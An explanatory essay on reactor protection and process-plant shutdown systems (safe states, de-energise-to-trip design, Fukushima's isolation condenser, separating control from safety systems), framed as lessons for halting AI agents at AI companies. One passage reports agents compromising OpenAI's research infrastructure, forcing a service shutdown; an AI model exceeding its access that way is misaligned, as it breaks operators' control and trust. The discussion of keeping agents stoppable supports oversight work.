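# Safe states and independent shutdown systems in nuclear and process plants, and what they teach about halting AI agents

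## Three things that may have to be stopped: a reactor, a chemical plant and a fleet of AI agents

A shutdown system is equipment used only to stop a plant when a dangerous condition appears. Nuclear engineers call it the reactor protection system, while in refineries, chemical works and other process plants it is usually called the safety instrumented system. Both industries distinguish it from the control system, which keeps the plant running at its intended settings. Both have also developed principles for keeping the shutdown system separate from the equipment that runs the plant, making its own failures stop the plant, and managing any processes that continue after the plant stops.

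AI companies now have a related problem. They run large numbers of AI agents, which are AI models that use tools and access (such as a command line, code repositories and login credentials) to act over many steps with little supervision. Many of these agents work on developer infrastructure, meaning the computers, code, deployment tools, identity systems and monitoring that an AI company uses to build and run its models. Halting agents means stopping them when they are already running, as distinct from declining to start or release them.

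### The reactor

A nuclear power station uses heat from fission to make steam, which turns a turbine. When the nucleus of a uranium-235 atom absorbs a neutron, it can split into lighter nuclei, releasing energy and two or three neutrons. Some of these neutrons split further nuclei, creating a chain reaction. If each fission leads on average to *k* more, after *n* rounds the rate of fission has changed by a factor of *k* to the power *n*. The power holds steady when *k* is 1, grows when *k* is above 1, and dies away when *k* is below 1.

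Control rods change *k* because they contain a material, such as boron or hafnium, that absorbs neutrons. Lowering them into the core slows the reaction, and lifting them speeds it up. In a scram, which is a rapid emergency shutdown, the rods usually go in all at once and push *k* well below 1.

The remaining essential part is the coolant. In a pressurized water reactor, a common type, water flows past the fuel under high pressure and carries heat to a steam generator, where it boils water in a separate circuit. The same flow that delivers energy to the turbine also keeps the fuel from overheating. The reactor sits inside the containment, a structure strong enough to hold in radioactive material if the equipment inside fails.

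Reactor designers must control the chain reaction, remove heat and confine radioactive material, according to *Safety Instrumented Systems* (2026), a university textbook by the Norwegian engineering professor Lundteigen. A scram, or emergency shutdown, stops only the chain reaction. Fission products left in the fuel keep producing decay heat, so the fuel still needs cooling.

### The process plant and its layers of protection

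The dangerous part of a chemical plant is often a closed vessel holding something hot, pressurized and reactive. If the reaction inside gives off heat, cooling water may run through a jacket around the vessel to carry it away. A sensor measures the temperature, and a controller compares the reading with the intended value and adjusts a valve to let through more or less water. The sensor then measures the effect, and the cycle repeats. This is called a control loop, and a large plant has hundreds of them.

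Control loops cope with ordinary disturbances, but some disturbances are too large or too sudden for them, and sometimes the control system itself is faulty. Either problem can let a vessel overheat, which is dangerous because most reactions speed up as they get warmer. Once the reaction makes heat faster than the jacket removes it, the temperature climbs at a growing rate, which chemists call a runaway reaction.

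Process engineers therefore arrange several defences in order, called layers of protection. Say the vessel normally runs at 80 °C and a pump that supplies the cooling water starts to fail.

At 83 °C the control loop opens the cooling valve wider, but with a weak pump this may not be enough. At 90 °C an alarm sounds in the control room, and an operator has some minutes to start a spare pump or open another valve by hand. Lundteigen points out that the operator usually relies on readings from the control system and acts through it, so these two layers are not fully independent.

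At 100 °C the shutdown system cuts off the feed of fresh reactant without waiting for an operator. This automatic action is called a trip, and engineers label its threshold "high-high" to distinguish it from the alarm's "high". The shutdown system has its own temperature sensor, logic unit and means of closing a valve.

If the trip fails or comes too late, the pressure keeps rising with the temperature until it forces open a relief valve. The simplest relief valve is a disc held down by a spring, with no electronics. The gas escapes to a flare, where it burns, and the pressure in the vessel falls. If the relief valve sticks too, the vessel or its pipework may leak. The remaining measures limit the damage. Gas detectors set off an emergency shutdown of the whole site, which also cuts electrical power that could ignite the leak. Walls and dikes catch the spill, and firefighting gives people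 time to get out.

The later measures are also the more disruptive ones, so they are used only after the milder ones have failed. A correction by the control loop disrupts nothing and an alarm takes an operator's attention, but a trip may spoil a batch and stop production, and an open relief valve sends product to be burned off. Some accidents skip the early steps, however. A cracked pipe or a load dropped by a crane can cause a leak while every temperature and pressure is normal, and then the gas detectors and the site-wide shutdown have to act first.

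Reactors have the same arrangement under an older name, defence in depth. The process industry took the idea over from nuclear engineering.

### What a demand is

Engineers use the word "demand" for an occasion when the shutdown system is needed. In the example, a demand occurs when the vessel actually overheats and neither the control loop nor the operator has corrected it. Tests are not demands, and neither are spurious trips, in which a faulty sensor shuts down a plant that is running normally.

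The design depends heavily on how often demands come. The main international standards for such systems put those with one demand a year or fewer in a low-demand class, which includes process-plant shutdown systems and car airbags. The emergency stop on a factory machine is in the high-demand class. Lundteigen reports some debate over the line and suspects that the standards' writers chose it for convenience, but the distinction is real. When a control valve jams, the fault shows within minutes because the temperature drifts. A shutdown valve may sit open for years, and if it has rusted in place, nobody knows until somebody tests it or a demand comes.

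For rarely used equipment the natural measure of quality is therefore the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the function does not work when a demand comes. Layers multiply these probabilities, as a rough calculation shows. Let the cooling fail seriously once in ten years, and let the operator miss or mishandle the alarm one time in ten. The shutdown system then faces a demand about once in a hundred years. If it fails on one demand in a hundred, and the relief valve does likewise, the vessel bursts about once in a million years:

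0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 per year

No single layer in that calculation is especially reliable. Because the layers work in combination, process plants can usually manage with functions from the two lowest of the standards' four reliability classes, which allow between one failure in ten demands and one in a thousand. Railway signalling has to meet the highest class because, as Lundteigen explains, one system alone is responsible for the green light and the position of the points. Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. If one power cut or wrong assumption disables two of them together, the calculated risk is far too low.

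### AI agents inside the companies that build them

In a software company, somebody who writes a change to the code normally submits it as a pull request, a proposal to alter the shared code. Automatic tests run, a reviewer reads the change, and deployment tools put it into service. If something then breaks, an engineer on call finds out why and repairs it. AI companies also run the experiments and training that produce new models.

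Agents now take part in nearly all of this. Every, an online publication, sent a reporter to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and described an agent on a researcher's laptop that detected a failed data export one night while the researcher and the on-call engineer were asleep. The agent had access to the internal systems it needed, worked through possible causes, and had the data ready by morning. In one OpenAI team, agents write, test and review proposed changes before human reviewers look at each one, and more than a dozen agents may review the largest changes. Agents that would monitor running systems for faults around the clock are still only planned there.

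Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses agents in much the same way. A Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they enter the company's code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an incident in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the affected machines with very little explanation, and Claude found the obscure setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. The same work would normally take a person two or three days. Agents also run research. One group studied how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents designed all their own experiments and closed 97% of a measured performance gap, compared with about 23% for two human researchers in a week. People had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

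*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defined internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organization that develops it, and acknowledged a significant gap in public knowledge of how companies did this. The companies have since published some numbers.

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from low single digits before February 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave roughly the same share for OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026). Across Google, AI writes 75% of new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and engineers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

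OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organization put in 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. Use of agents for technical help and monitoring experiments grew notably over the year, but high-level planning remained a minimal part of their work. People still intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

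These numbers are easy to overinterpret, because an hour of an agent's running time is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's work, and lines of code are a poor measure of output. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has given two differing accounts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, with some components becoming automated and humans still involved. In late November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment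 for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both accounts may be true, since many steps can speed up while a slow one, such as the supply of computing power, still limits the whole process.

### Use and dependence

The published figures have a more basic limitation, which is that they measure how much work agents do rather than what happens when they stop. A chemical plant's yearly output doesn't show how long its vessels can go without cooling water. Similarly, agents could write 80% of the code at each of two companies, and halting them might only slow the development of new features at one, while the other might find within hours that nobody on duty can repair a failing system.

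Telling the cases apart would require knowing which services need an agent to keep running, how long the infrastructure stays healthy with the agents off, and how many employees can still repair what agents wrote. The companies' headline figures cover none of this, and the scattered evidence available is mixed. Emma Tang, who heads a data infrastructure team at OpenAI, told Every that when something breaks, the person who submitted the code often cannot help because they never fully understood it, and her team inherits the problem: "Nobody owns it anymore except us." OpenAI also reports that researchers ask fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and that one team has stopped holding its help sessions, which suggests that agents have taken over a job people used to do for one another. But people who intervene in half of the longer tasks presumably retain some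 understanding of how the systems work.

The need to halt agents has already arisen. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service its training ran on after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In a plant, such an incident would count as a demand, meaning an event that requires a safety system to act.

But shutdown engineering relies on physical facts that have no obvious counterpart in software. Gravity can pull control rods into a core, a spring can close a valve when the power fails, and a reactor cannot rewrite the logic of its own protection system. AI agents, however, write and review code for the infrastructure that people would need to stop them. Some shutdown principles may depend on these physical facts, while others may hold for anything that people might have to stop, and the question is which are which. The rule that people must test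 a rarely used safeguard before they need it seems likely to hold generally.

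## The safe state, and designing failures to lead to it

Anyone who stops a plant or a fleet of AI agents needs to know what condition to leave it in. The process industry's main standard for shutdown systems is IEC 61511. Its 2003 edition, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009), defines a safe state as the "state of the process when safety is achieved", and safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. A vessel full of hot, poisonous liquid can therefore be in a safe state if the risk of its bursting or leaking is acceptably low.

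According to a note to the definition, a process may have to pass through several intermediate safe states before it reaches the final one. Some safe states also last only while something keeps controlling the process, and that control may be needed indefinitely. Unlike a parked car with the brake on, a reactor needs further attention after a scram because of its decay heat, so Lundteigen gives the safe state of a nuclear plant as one in which the cooling water keeps running.

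Lundteigen also distinguishes the safe state of the plant from the safe state of each device that protects it. If an offshore platform is safe when gas stops flowing, the safe state of the valve in the gas line is closed. Engineers have to define the plant's safe state first, because a valve that closes reliably doesn't protect a plant that needs it open.

### Fail-safe, fault-tolerant and fail-operational

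A fail-safe device moves to its safe state by itself when certain faults occur. General Design Criterion 23 makes this a legal requirement for American reactors, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission restates the criterion in *Criteria for Safety Systems* (1996). When the protection system loses its energy supply, becomes disconnected or meets a harsh environment that its designers had to consider, it must fail into a safe state or one "demonstrated to be acceptable on some other defined basis".

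The alternative is for equipment with no position that is safe in every situation. For example, a valve driven by an electric motor normally stays where it is when the motor loses power. The designer may be able to show by analysis that this is tolerable, but the criterion puts the burden of proof on them.

Fail-safe is easily confused with fault-tolerant. If a wire breaks in a fail-safe shutdown system, the plant trips. In a fault-tolerant system, another channel keeps the protection working and production continues. Lundteigen measures hardware fault tolerance as the number of devices that can fail without the function being lost, so a set of three sensors, any one of which can trip the plant, has a fault tolerance of two. A single spring-closed valve has a fault tolerance of zero but can still be fail-safe.

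A "fail-operational" service has to continue after a fault because stopping it would be dangerous. Designers usually achieve this with fault-tolerant equipment. In practice, people use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. Lundteigen's own list of measures for "fail-safe design" includes redundancy, alarms and regular testing as well as springs.

### De-energise-to-trip

The usual way to make equipment fail-safe is called de-energise-to-trip. Power holds the equipment in its running position, and removing the power lets it move to its safe position.

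In a typical pressurized water reactor, electromagnetic grips hold the control rods above the core. The current for the grips runs through circuit breakers, and the protection system keeps the breakers closed by sending them a continuous signal. When a temperature or pressure goes out of range, the signal stops. The breakers open, the grips lose their current, and the rods fall into the core within a few seconds. A cut cable or a dead power supply also removes the current, so the rods fall without anything having to diagnose the fault.

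The design doesn't depend on gravity. In most boiling water reactors, where the steam for the turbine forms inside the reactor vessel, the rods enter from below, and water from high-pressure tanks can push them up. Compressed air holds the tanks' outlet valves shut, and electrically operated pilot valves keep the air in. If the current fails, the pilot valves let the air out, the outlet valves spring open, and the water drives the rods into the core. The design does need energy that is stored beforehand and can be released without electrical power.

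A spring usually stores the energy that closes a process plant's shutdown valve. Compressed air holds the valve open against the spring, and a small electromagnetic valve, called a solenoid valve, keeps the air from escaping. If the logic unit cuts the solenoid's current or an air hose bursts, the air escapes and the spring closes the shutdown valve.

The sensors need similar treatment, because a dead sensor that seemed to show a normal temperature would disable the trip. Many industrial transmitters represent their lowest reading by a current of 4 milliamps and their highest by 20. A broken wire carries no current, so the logic unit can recognize the reading as invalid and trip. *The Damage and Accident Responses at the Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, by the Investigation Committee of the Japanese government's inquiry into the 2011 accident, reports that the plant's reactor pressure transmitters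 used this current range. At Big Rock Point, a small American reactor whose protection system the NRC reviewed, low voltage on the protection system's own supply was also a reason for a scram.

The drawback is that a blown fuse can stop the plant. Lundteigen treats the higher rate of spurious trips as a consequence of putting safety ahead of production. The method also covers only the faults that designers planned for. A spring cannot close a valve that has seized, and a failed sensor can keep giving a believable reading. The reading from one water-level gauge in Fukushima Daiichi's Unit 1 stayed almost fixed at 1.7 metres below the top of the fuel from about 12:35 on March 12, 2011. The Investigation Committee thought that water had probably evaporated from the gauge's own pipes, which would have produced a steady reading whatever the water level in the reactor.

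### Functions that need power to act

Some safety functions instead need power to act, a design called energise-to-trip. A deluge system, for example, drenches process equipment with water during a fire. If its valve opened whenever a fuse blew, water would pour over motors and electrical cabinets without a fire, and might use up the supply firefighters would need later. Plants therefore commonly keep the valve shut when the signal is lost and use power to open it. A car's airbag also needs a current to inflate. Lundteigen notes that an airbag that inflates during normal driving can make the driver lose control.

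With this arrangement, faults become silent. Take a wire that breaks on average once in fifty years. In a de-energise-to-trip circuit it causes one spurious trip in fifty years, and everybody notices. In an energise-to-trip circuit nothing happens until the next test or the next fire. If staff test the circuit once a year, a break goes unnoticed for half a year on average. The chance that the function is dead when a fire starts is then about

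0.02 per year × 0.5 years = 0.01

If a function may fail on no more than one demand in a hundred, that one wire accounts for all the failures allowed. Designers can remove most of this risk by running a monitoring current through the wire, too weak to open the valve, and raising an alarm if the current stops. If the monitoring catches nine breaks in ten and repairs take a day, the wire's probability of failure on demand falls to roughly 0.001.

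The power supply needs as much care as the wire, because the fire may burn through the cable that feeds the valve. If a device cannot be fail-safe, Lundteigen calls for extra sources of energy or communication that will survive the emergency, such as local batteries or tanks of pressurized fluid.

### Which way should a valve fail?

A manufacturer can fit a valve's spring to close the valve or open it, so somebody has to choose. Suppose the reaction vessel from the layers-of-protection example, with its feed and cooling jacket, also has a vent at the top.

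The feed valve should normally fail closed, because fresh reactant would fuel a runaway. Closing it doesn't end the danger at once, since the reactant already in the vessel keeps giving off heat. There are exceptions. Lundteigen mentions processes that must continue until a particular reaction is complete to avoid a runaway, and cutting off an ingredient partway through one of those could leave an unstable mixture.

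The cooling-water valve should fail open, to remove the heat that the remaining reactant produces. Full cooling may spoil the batch. It could also be dangerous if the feed were still running, because cooling slows the reaction, and the unreacted material that builds up can react all at once when the vessel warms again. The closed feed valve limits that build-up, so the failure positions of the two valves must be chosen together. The open valve also needs water pressure, and the power cut that opened it may well have stopped the pump, in which case the plant needs a water tank on high ground or a pump with its own diesel engine.

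Whether the vent valve should fail open or closed depends on where the pipe leads. If it leads to a flare that can burn the gas, failing open relieves the pressure at little risk. But if twenty vessels share one flare, a power cut across the site opens all twenty vents at once, and the flare may not be able to burn that much gas. If the pipe leads to the open air and the gas is poisonous, a vent that fails open would release poisonous gas in every power cut. The vent should then fail closed, with the relief valve there to prevent a burst.

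### The isolation condenser at Fukushima Daiichi

The vent's designers can find out where the pipe leads before they choose. But at Fukushima Daiichi's Unit 1, a boiling water reactor, the designers had to decide in advance how certain valves would behave when nobody would know which of two hazards was present.

Unit 1 had two isolation condensers, which remove decay heat when the reactor is cut off from its turbine. In each one, steam from the reactor flows through tubes in a tank of water, gives up its heat to the tank and condenses, and the condensed water runs back to the reactor. The loop works by natural circulation, without a pump, and the American Nuclear Society says such tanks hold about eight hours' supply of water. *Evaluation of operating conditions of Isolation Condenser, Unit1* (2011), by the station's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, describes the valve layout. Each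 loop had two valves inside the containment and two outside. Three were normally open, and operators used the fourth to start and stop the condenser.

These pipes are also a hazard, because they carry reactor steam out through the containment wall. If one broke outside the wall, the reactor's water could escape past the containment. A detection circuit therefore monitored the pipes for a break and could signal the valves to close. The circuit ran on battery-backed direct current and could not detect anything without it. The designers followed the fail-safe rule and made the loss of direct current produce the same closing signal, according to *Lessons Learned from the Nuclear Accident at the Fukushima Daiichi* (2012), by the American industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

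On March 11, 2011, a tsunami flooded the generators, batteries and power panels. There is no sign that a pipe had broken. The Investigation Committee ruled out damage before the tsunami that would have stopped the reactor vessel or its connected lines from containing their contents, and TEPCO's inspection that October found no sign that coolant had escaped from the condensers' pipes outside the containment. The reactor urgently needed cooling, and the closing signal acted against the system that could have supplied it without pumps. *Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident and Thereafter* calls the arrangement "a fail-dangerous system" under those circumstances.

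The actual sequence was more complicated. Operators had been switching one condenser on and off to keep the reactor from cooling too fast. TEPCO's *Status of heat removal in the isolation condenser at Unit-1* records that they stopped it at 15:34, three minutes before the blackout. Yet the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014) attributes the condenser's shutdown to "failsafe control logic". By TEPCO's timeline, the logic cannot have stopped the condenser, which was already idle, but it probably made restarting harder. When some battery power returned at about 18:00, operators found that a second outer valve, which should have been open, had also closed. They suspected that the inner valves had closed too.

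How far the inner valves closed is still uncertain. Their motors ran on alternating current, and according to a lecture from Seoul National University, the valves would stay in position if that supply alone failed. Loss of direct current would trigger a signal to close, but the valves could move only while their motors had power, so their final position depended on the order and timing of the two failures. The Science Council of Japan (2017) estimates that the isolation valves closed almost completely. TEPCO inferred that the inner valves of one loop had stayed partly open, because the water in that loop's tank fell from its normal 80% to 65%, and only steam from the reactor could have boiled it away.

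The operators could not see any of this, because the power failure had also put out the lamps that showed the valves' positions. At first they assumed the condenser was working. At 18:18 they opened the two outer valves and noticed steam, which soon stopped. At 18:25 they closed one of the valves, partly out of concern that the tank had run low. According to INPO, the senior managers in the emergency centres were never properly told of this, and staff at the site worried more about Unit 2 although Unit 1 was in greater need.

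TEPCO later simulated a condenser running without interruption from 18:18 and concluded that it would have delayed the damage but not prevented it. By 18:18, the water in the reactor had already fallen to about the top of the fuel. Hydrogen from the overheating fuel would have filled the condenser's tubes within an hour and blocked the steam. The simulation starts more than two and a half hours after the blackout, so it doesn't cover the case that matters most for judging the valve logic, in which the condenser kept running from 15:37 with most of its water left.

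IEC 61511 ties each safety function to "a specific hazardous event", and the Unit 1 design was correct for the event it addressed. With a broken pipe, the safe position for the valves was closed. With an intact pipe and a hot core, it was open. A circuit without power cannot distinguish the two situations, so the designers had to choose a default in advance. Closing is the better default if

chance of a broken pipe × harm from the leak > chance that the reactor needs the condenser × harm from overheating

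with both chances estimated for a plant that has just lost its control power. The answer depends on why the power has gone. If one fuse blows on an ordinary day, the reactor has other means of cooling, and closing the valves costs little while guarding against a leak that nobody could detect. If a flood has destroyed the batteries, the other cooling systems have probably failed too, and the condenser may be all that is left. The closing signal is the same in either case. An earthquake shortly beforehand, as at Fukushima, complicates the choice because it makes a broken pipe more likely as well.

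Leaving the valves where they were might be defensible under the second option in Criterion 23, but it would not have been enough at Unit 1, because the operators had just closed one. When no single state is safe in every scenario, Lundteigen advises choosing the safe state for the most critical operating mode. That works only if someone has thought of the scenario. Trains present the same conflict. A train is normally safe when it is stopped, but if it catches fire in a tunnel, the driver should usually keep going until it is outside.

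### An aircraft in flight

Some systems have no safe way to stop. Lundteigen gives an aircraft's safe state as continuing to the nearest suitable airport, which fits the note in IEC 61511 about safe states that last only under continuous control. The aircraft can stay in this state only as long as its fuel and working equipment allow. For this reason, regulators require twin-engined airliners crossing oceans to stay within a set flying time of an airport, often three hours on one engine.

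De-energise-to-trip cannot protect an aircraft's flight controls, because no fixed position of the rudder and elevators would land the aircraft. The controls have to be fail-operational, so designers install several computers with separate electrical and hydraulic supplies. Fail-safe design still applies to the individual computers. A flight computer that detects a fault in itself should normally switch itself off, because it would do more harm by continuing to send wrong commands, but this is safe only while another computer can control the aircraft.

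## Keeping the shutdown system separate from the control system

A fail-safe trip protects well against a dead power supply or a broken wire, but not against a sensor that keeps sending a believable wrong reading. The danger is greater if the control system uses the same reading to run the plant. Both the nuclear and process industries therefore keep their control and shutdown systems apart, though neither requires complete separation.

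### The argument for separation

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Failures of the control system are a common reason for needing a shutdown.
2. If the two systems share a part, some faults in that part can create the danger and also stop the shutdown system from responding to it.
3. A single fault of this kind gets past two layers of protection at once, so the plant is much less safe than the number of layers suggests.
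4. Designers should therefore share as few parts as possible, and should show that the failure of each shared part would be harmless.

IEC 61511 supports the first premise. Its 2003 edition, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, warns that part of the control system may itself start a dangerous event. Unless engineers build the control system to the standard's requirements, they must assume it reduces risk by a factor of less than ten. General Design Criterion 25, an American reactor rule, requires the protection system to keep the fuel within its limits after any single malfunction of the equipment that controls the chain reaction, such as an accidental withdrawal of control rods.

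The control system causes the danger more often in some plants than in others. When something else causes it, such as a dropped load, a part shared by the control and shutdown systems matters only if it happens to be broken at the time.

The word "some" in the second premise also matters. Suppose the two systems share a power supply, and the shutdown system is de-energise-to-trip. If the supply goes dead, the control system fails and the plant trips, so no harm follows. But a voltage surge from the same supply might destroy the electronics of both systems and leave the shutdown valve open. To show that a shared part is harmless, engineers have to check every way it can fail.

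### When the controller and the trip read the same gauge

A hypothetical tank is ten metres high, with liquid flowing in through a valve and out to the rest of the plant. A controller holds the level at six metres by adjusting the inlet valve. A trip should close a separate shutdown valve if the level reaches nine metres. To save money, the designers have fitted one level gauge and connected it to both systems.

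One day the gauge sticks at 5.8 metres. The controller opens the inlet valve slightly to make up the missing 20 centimetres. The reading doesn't change, so the controller keeps opening the valve until it is wide open. The real level passes six metres, then nine. The trip does nothing because its input is still 5.8 metres, and the tank overflows even though every component except the gauge has worked as designed.

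The high-level alarm probably uses the same gauge too. HSE's *Control systems*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives one in ten as the typical assumed rate at which operators fail to respond correctly in a well-designed system, but here the operator gets no warning.

Other faults in the gauge are less serious. If it sticks at 6.2 metres, the controller closes the inlet valve and the tank slowly empties, which may damage a pump but won't cause an overflow. A broken wire would trip the plant.

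Rough numbers show what the saving costs. Say that something starts to overfill the tank once in ten years, that a stuck gauge is responsible for one in five of these events, and that a trip with its own gauge fails on one demand in a hundred. With separate gauges, the tank overflows about once in a thousand years:

0.1 per year × 0.01 = 0.001 per year

With a shared gauge, the trip still works 99 times in 100 against the other causes, but never against a stuck gauge:

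0.08 per year × 0.01 + 0.02 per year × 1 ≈ 0.021 per year

The tank now overflows about once in 48 years, and almost all of the risk comes from the gauge. Making the trip's logic unit or valve more reliable would barely help. A note in IEC 61511 describes the same problem. When a shared component fails, it immediately creates a demand to which the shutdown system may be unable to respond.

It is better to give each system its own gauge and raise an alarm when the two disagree, so that staff can find a stuck gauge while the other one still works. A shared gauge is in constant use, so its faults show up sooner than those of an idle gauge, but in this case the first sign of a fault would be a flooded site.

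The same reasoning applies to valves. If the controller and the trip share an inlet valve and it jams open, the jam causes overfilling and prevents the trip from stopping it.

### What Criterion 24 and IEC 61511 require

General Design Criterion 24 governs the separation of protection and control systems in American power reactors. The two systems may share components, but the failure of any single control component, or the failure or removal from service of any single shared protection component, must leave "intact a system satisfying all reliability, redundancy, and independence requirements" (eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations). The criterion also limits connections between the two systems so that they do not significantly impair safety.

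The word "all" makes the test strict. Suppose a reactor has four protection channels for water level, each with its own sensor, and trips when any two indicate danger. The control system also uses channel A's signal. If A sticks, the control system may drive the level towards danger, and channels B, C and D must meet every requirement without A. Criterion 21, for example, requires that no single failure remove the protection. If B now fails too, C and D can still trip the reactor, so the design passes.

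With only three channels, the same arrangement would not pass. After A sticks and B fails, only C still works, and the system needs two channels to trip. The designers would have to add a fourth channel or give the control system its own sensor. The criterion also covers removal from service, so the design has to pass the same test while the shared channel is off for maintenance.

Under IEC 61511, by contrast, a plant owner who doesn't build the control system to the standard must keep it separate enough that it cannot compromise the shutdown system. The two systems may not share a device whose failure would create a need for the safety function that relies on it until someone has analysed the arrangement and found the total risk tolerable.

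The tank could therefore fail Criterion 24 but meet IEC 61511. Criterion 24 would rule out a single shared gauge however rarely it stuck, because its failure would leave the tank unprotected. Under IEC 61511, the owner could argue that an overflow once in 48 years is acceptable if the tank holds water and stands over a drain, but could hardly argue this for petrol. Criterion 24 needs no estimate of how often things fail, which is useful when data are poor, but it can require expensive equipment where little is at stake. IEC 61511 allows protection to match the hazard, but relies on honest and competent estimates.

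Nuclear rules also take into account how hazardous a facility is. NRC guidance on non-power facilities, which include research reactors, is based on the principle that most of them can keep the risk to the public acceptably small without separating the protection system from other subsystems.

Criterion 24 concentrates on single failures, while IEC 61511 also requires an assessment of what could disable several layers together, including layers that share no parts. Its example is material that plugs both the relief valves and the shutdown system's sensors. The introduction to the American criteria states that the requirements for simultaneous, non-random failures are not yet fully worked out, and lists Criterion 24 among the criteria affected.

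### Separating the equipment and the data

Physical separation protects against fire, flood, heat and falling objects. The control system and the shutdown system go in different cabinets, preferably in different rooms, and their cables follow different routes. Reactor designers apply the same principle within the protection system. NRC material on safety-grade circuits calls for routing or shielding them so that a mechanical failure in one system cannot disable the circuits of its backup. If an ordinary circuit runs with the safety circuits, one accepted treatment is to label it and apply the safety requirements to it too.

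Even when the control and shutdown systems are in cabinets in different rooms, a wire may still connect them. A short circuit at one end could put a damaging voltage on the wire, so designers add electrical isolation. A typical isolator converts the signal into light and back, which passes the reading but blocks the damaging voltage. *Safety System 41*, a handbook chapter on safety-system design, recommends isolation at every interface between the control and safety systems. IEC 61511 adds that each sensor and valve in the shutdown system should normally have its own wiring.

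Functional separation means giving the shutdown system as few jobs as possible besides shutting down the plant. Engineers may want to add others, such as running the start-up sequence, because the equipment is already there. IEC 61511 allows this, but any hardware or software that could interfere with a safety function must meet the requirements for the most demanding safety function in the system. The standard also normally requires a manual control, such as an emergency stop button, that works without the logic unit, so that operators can shut down the plant even if the shutdown system's software has failed.

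For data, the direction of flow matters most. Sending readings from the shutdown system to the control room is useful, and fairly safe if nothing can return by the same route. Engineers can guarantee one-way flow, for example by using an optical fibre with only a transmitter at the shutdown system's end and only a receiver at the other. A control system that fails, or that an intruder has taken over, then cannot send anything to the shutdown system through the link.

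Data flowing towards the shutdown system are harder to justify. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Design of Instrumentation and Control Systems for Nuclear Power Plants* gives special consideration to links that carry data to a system in a higher safety class than the sender. Some plants need such a link, for example because they make several products in the same vessel and the right trip temperature may depend on the recipe. IEC 61511 recommends letting the control system write only to specific values, with a check that the shutdown system has received the right selection. If staff choose bypasses on the control system and then download them to the shutdown system, a fault in the control system may disable the protection. The standard warns that this makes the control system itself safety-related.

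### Who may change or bypass the shutdown system

Separate equipment offers little protection if one engineer can alter both systems by mistake. Control software changes often because operators want better quality or higher output, but shutdown logic should change rarely. Before anyone modifies a shutdown system, IEC 61511 requires formal authorization and an analysis of how the change would affect safety. Engineers must then test that the change works and has not damaged the unmodified parts. Changes to the control system also need a review, because they may alter how often the shutdown system is needed.

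The 2003 edition also restricts logic that might change by itself. Owners may use some general-purpose logic units based on their record elsewhere. If such a unit is in the second-lowest reliability class, a formal assessment must show that it uses neither artificial intelligence nor "dynamic reconfiguration", which broadly means rearranging its own operation while running.

In the United States, the NRC is clarifying which changes reactor owners may make to protection systems without its prior approval. Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026) reports that older guidance had given owners the "mistaken impression" that they could not make digital replacements of the reactor protection system without that approval. The November 2026 draft removes the wording that gave this impression. It does not change Criterion 24, but owners may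 make more of the judgements about new digital equipment themselves. The draft also clarifies that the guidance on qualitative assessment is meant to address software faults that could disable several channels at once.

A bypass switches off a protective function while the plant keeps running, usually so technicians can test or repair the function. Without bypasses, many tests would require a shutdown. But a forgotten bypass is as dangerous as a broken sensor, and the time spent in short bypasses adds up. If a function fails on one demand in a hundred and technicians bypass it for 88 hours a year, about 1% of the time, its chance of being unavailable roughly doubles. The risk is greater if they bypass it during a start-up, when conditions are less steady and a demand is more likely.

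IEC 61511 tells designers to minimize the need to bypass safety functions and to protect bypass switches with key locks or passwords. An alarm or a procedure must alert the operator to any bypass, and the bypass must not disable the alarms or the manual shutdown. Written procedures must specify what will protect the plant during a bypass. When a safety function without a backup has a known fault and the plant keeps running during repairs, the temporary measures must reduce risk at least as much as the function did when it worked.

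The standard also normally requires the shutdown system to hold the plant in its safe state after a trip until someone resets it, so the control system can't restart the process just because a reading has returned to normal.

### The case for combining the two systems

Many plants are nevertheless moving towards closer integration. *Integrated and Separate* (2017), guidance from the 61508 Association, a functional-safety industry group, describes a range of designs. In the traditional "air-gapped" design, the control and shutdown systems have separate logic units, networks and engineering computers, often from different suppliers. An "interfaced" design adds a simple data link. "Integrated" systems keep separate logic units but share a network and sometimes an engineering computer. In a "common" system, one logic unit does both jobs. In 2017 the Association found that integrated designs were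 becoming more prevalent, while designs with a single logic unit were still rare.

Money is one reason to combine the control and shutdown systems. Chemical Processing's *Designing Instrumentation and Control for Process Safety* lists lower installed cost, a single supplier, and simpler training and spare parts as the apparent benefits of combining them. Control Engineering's *Separating process control and safety systems* adds that engineers can simulate the whole system more easily. Combining the systems also removes custom-built links between two makers' products, and those links can fail or be misconfigured.

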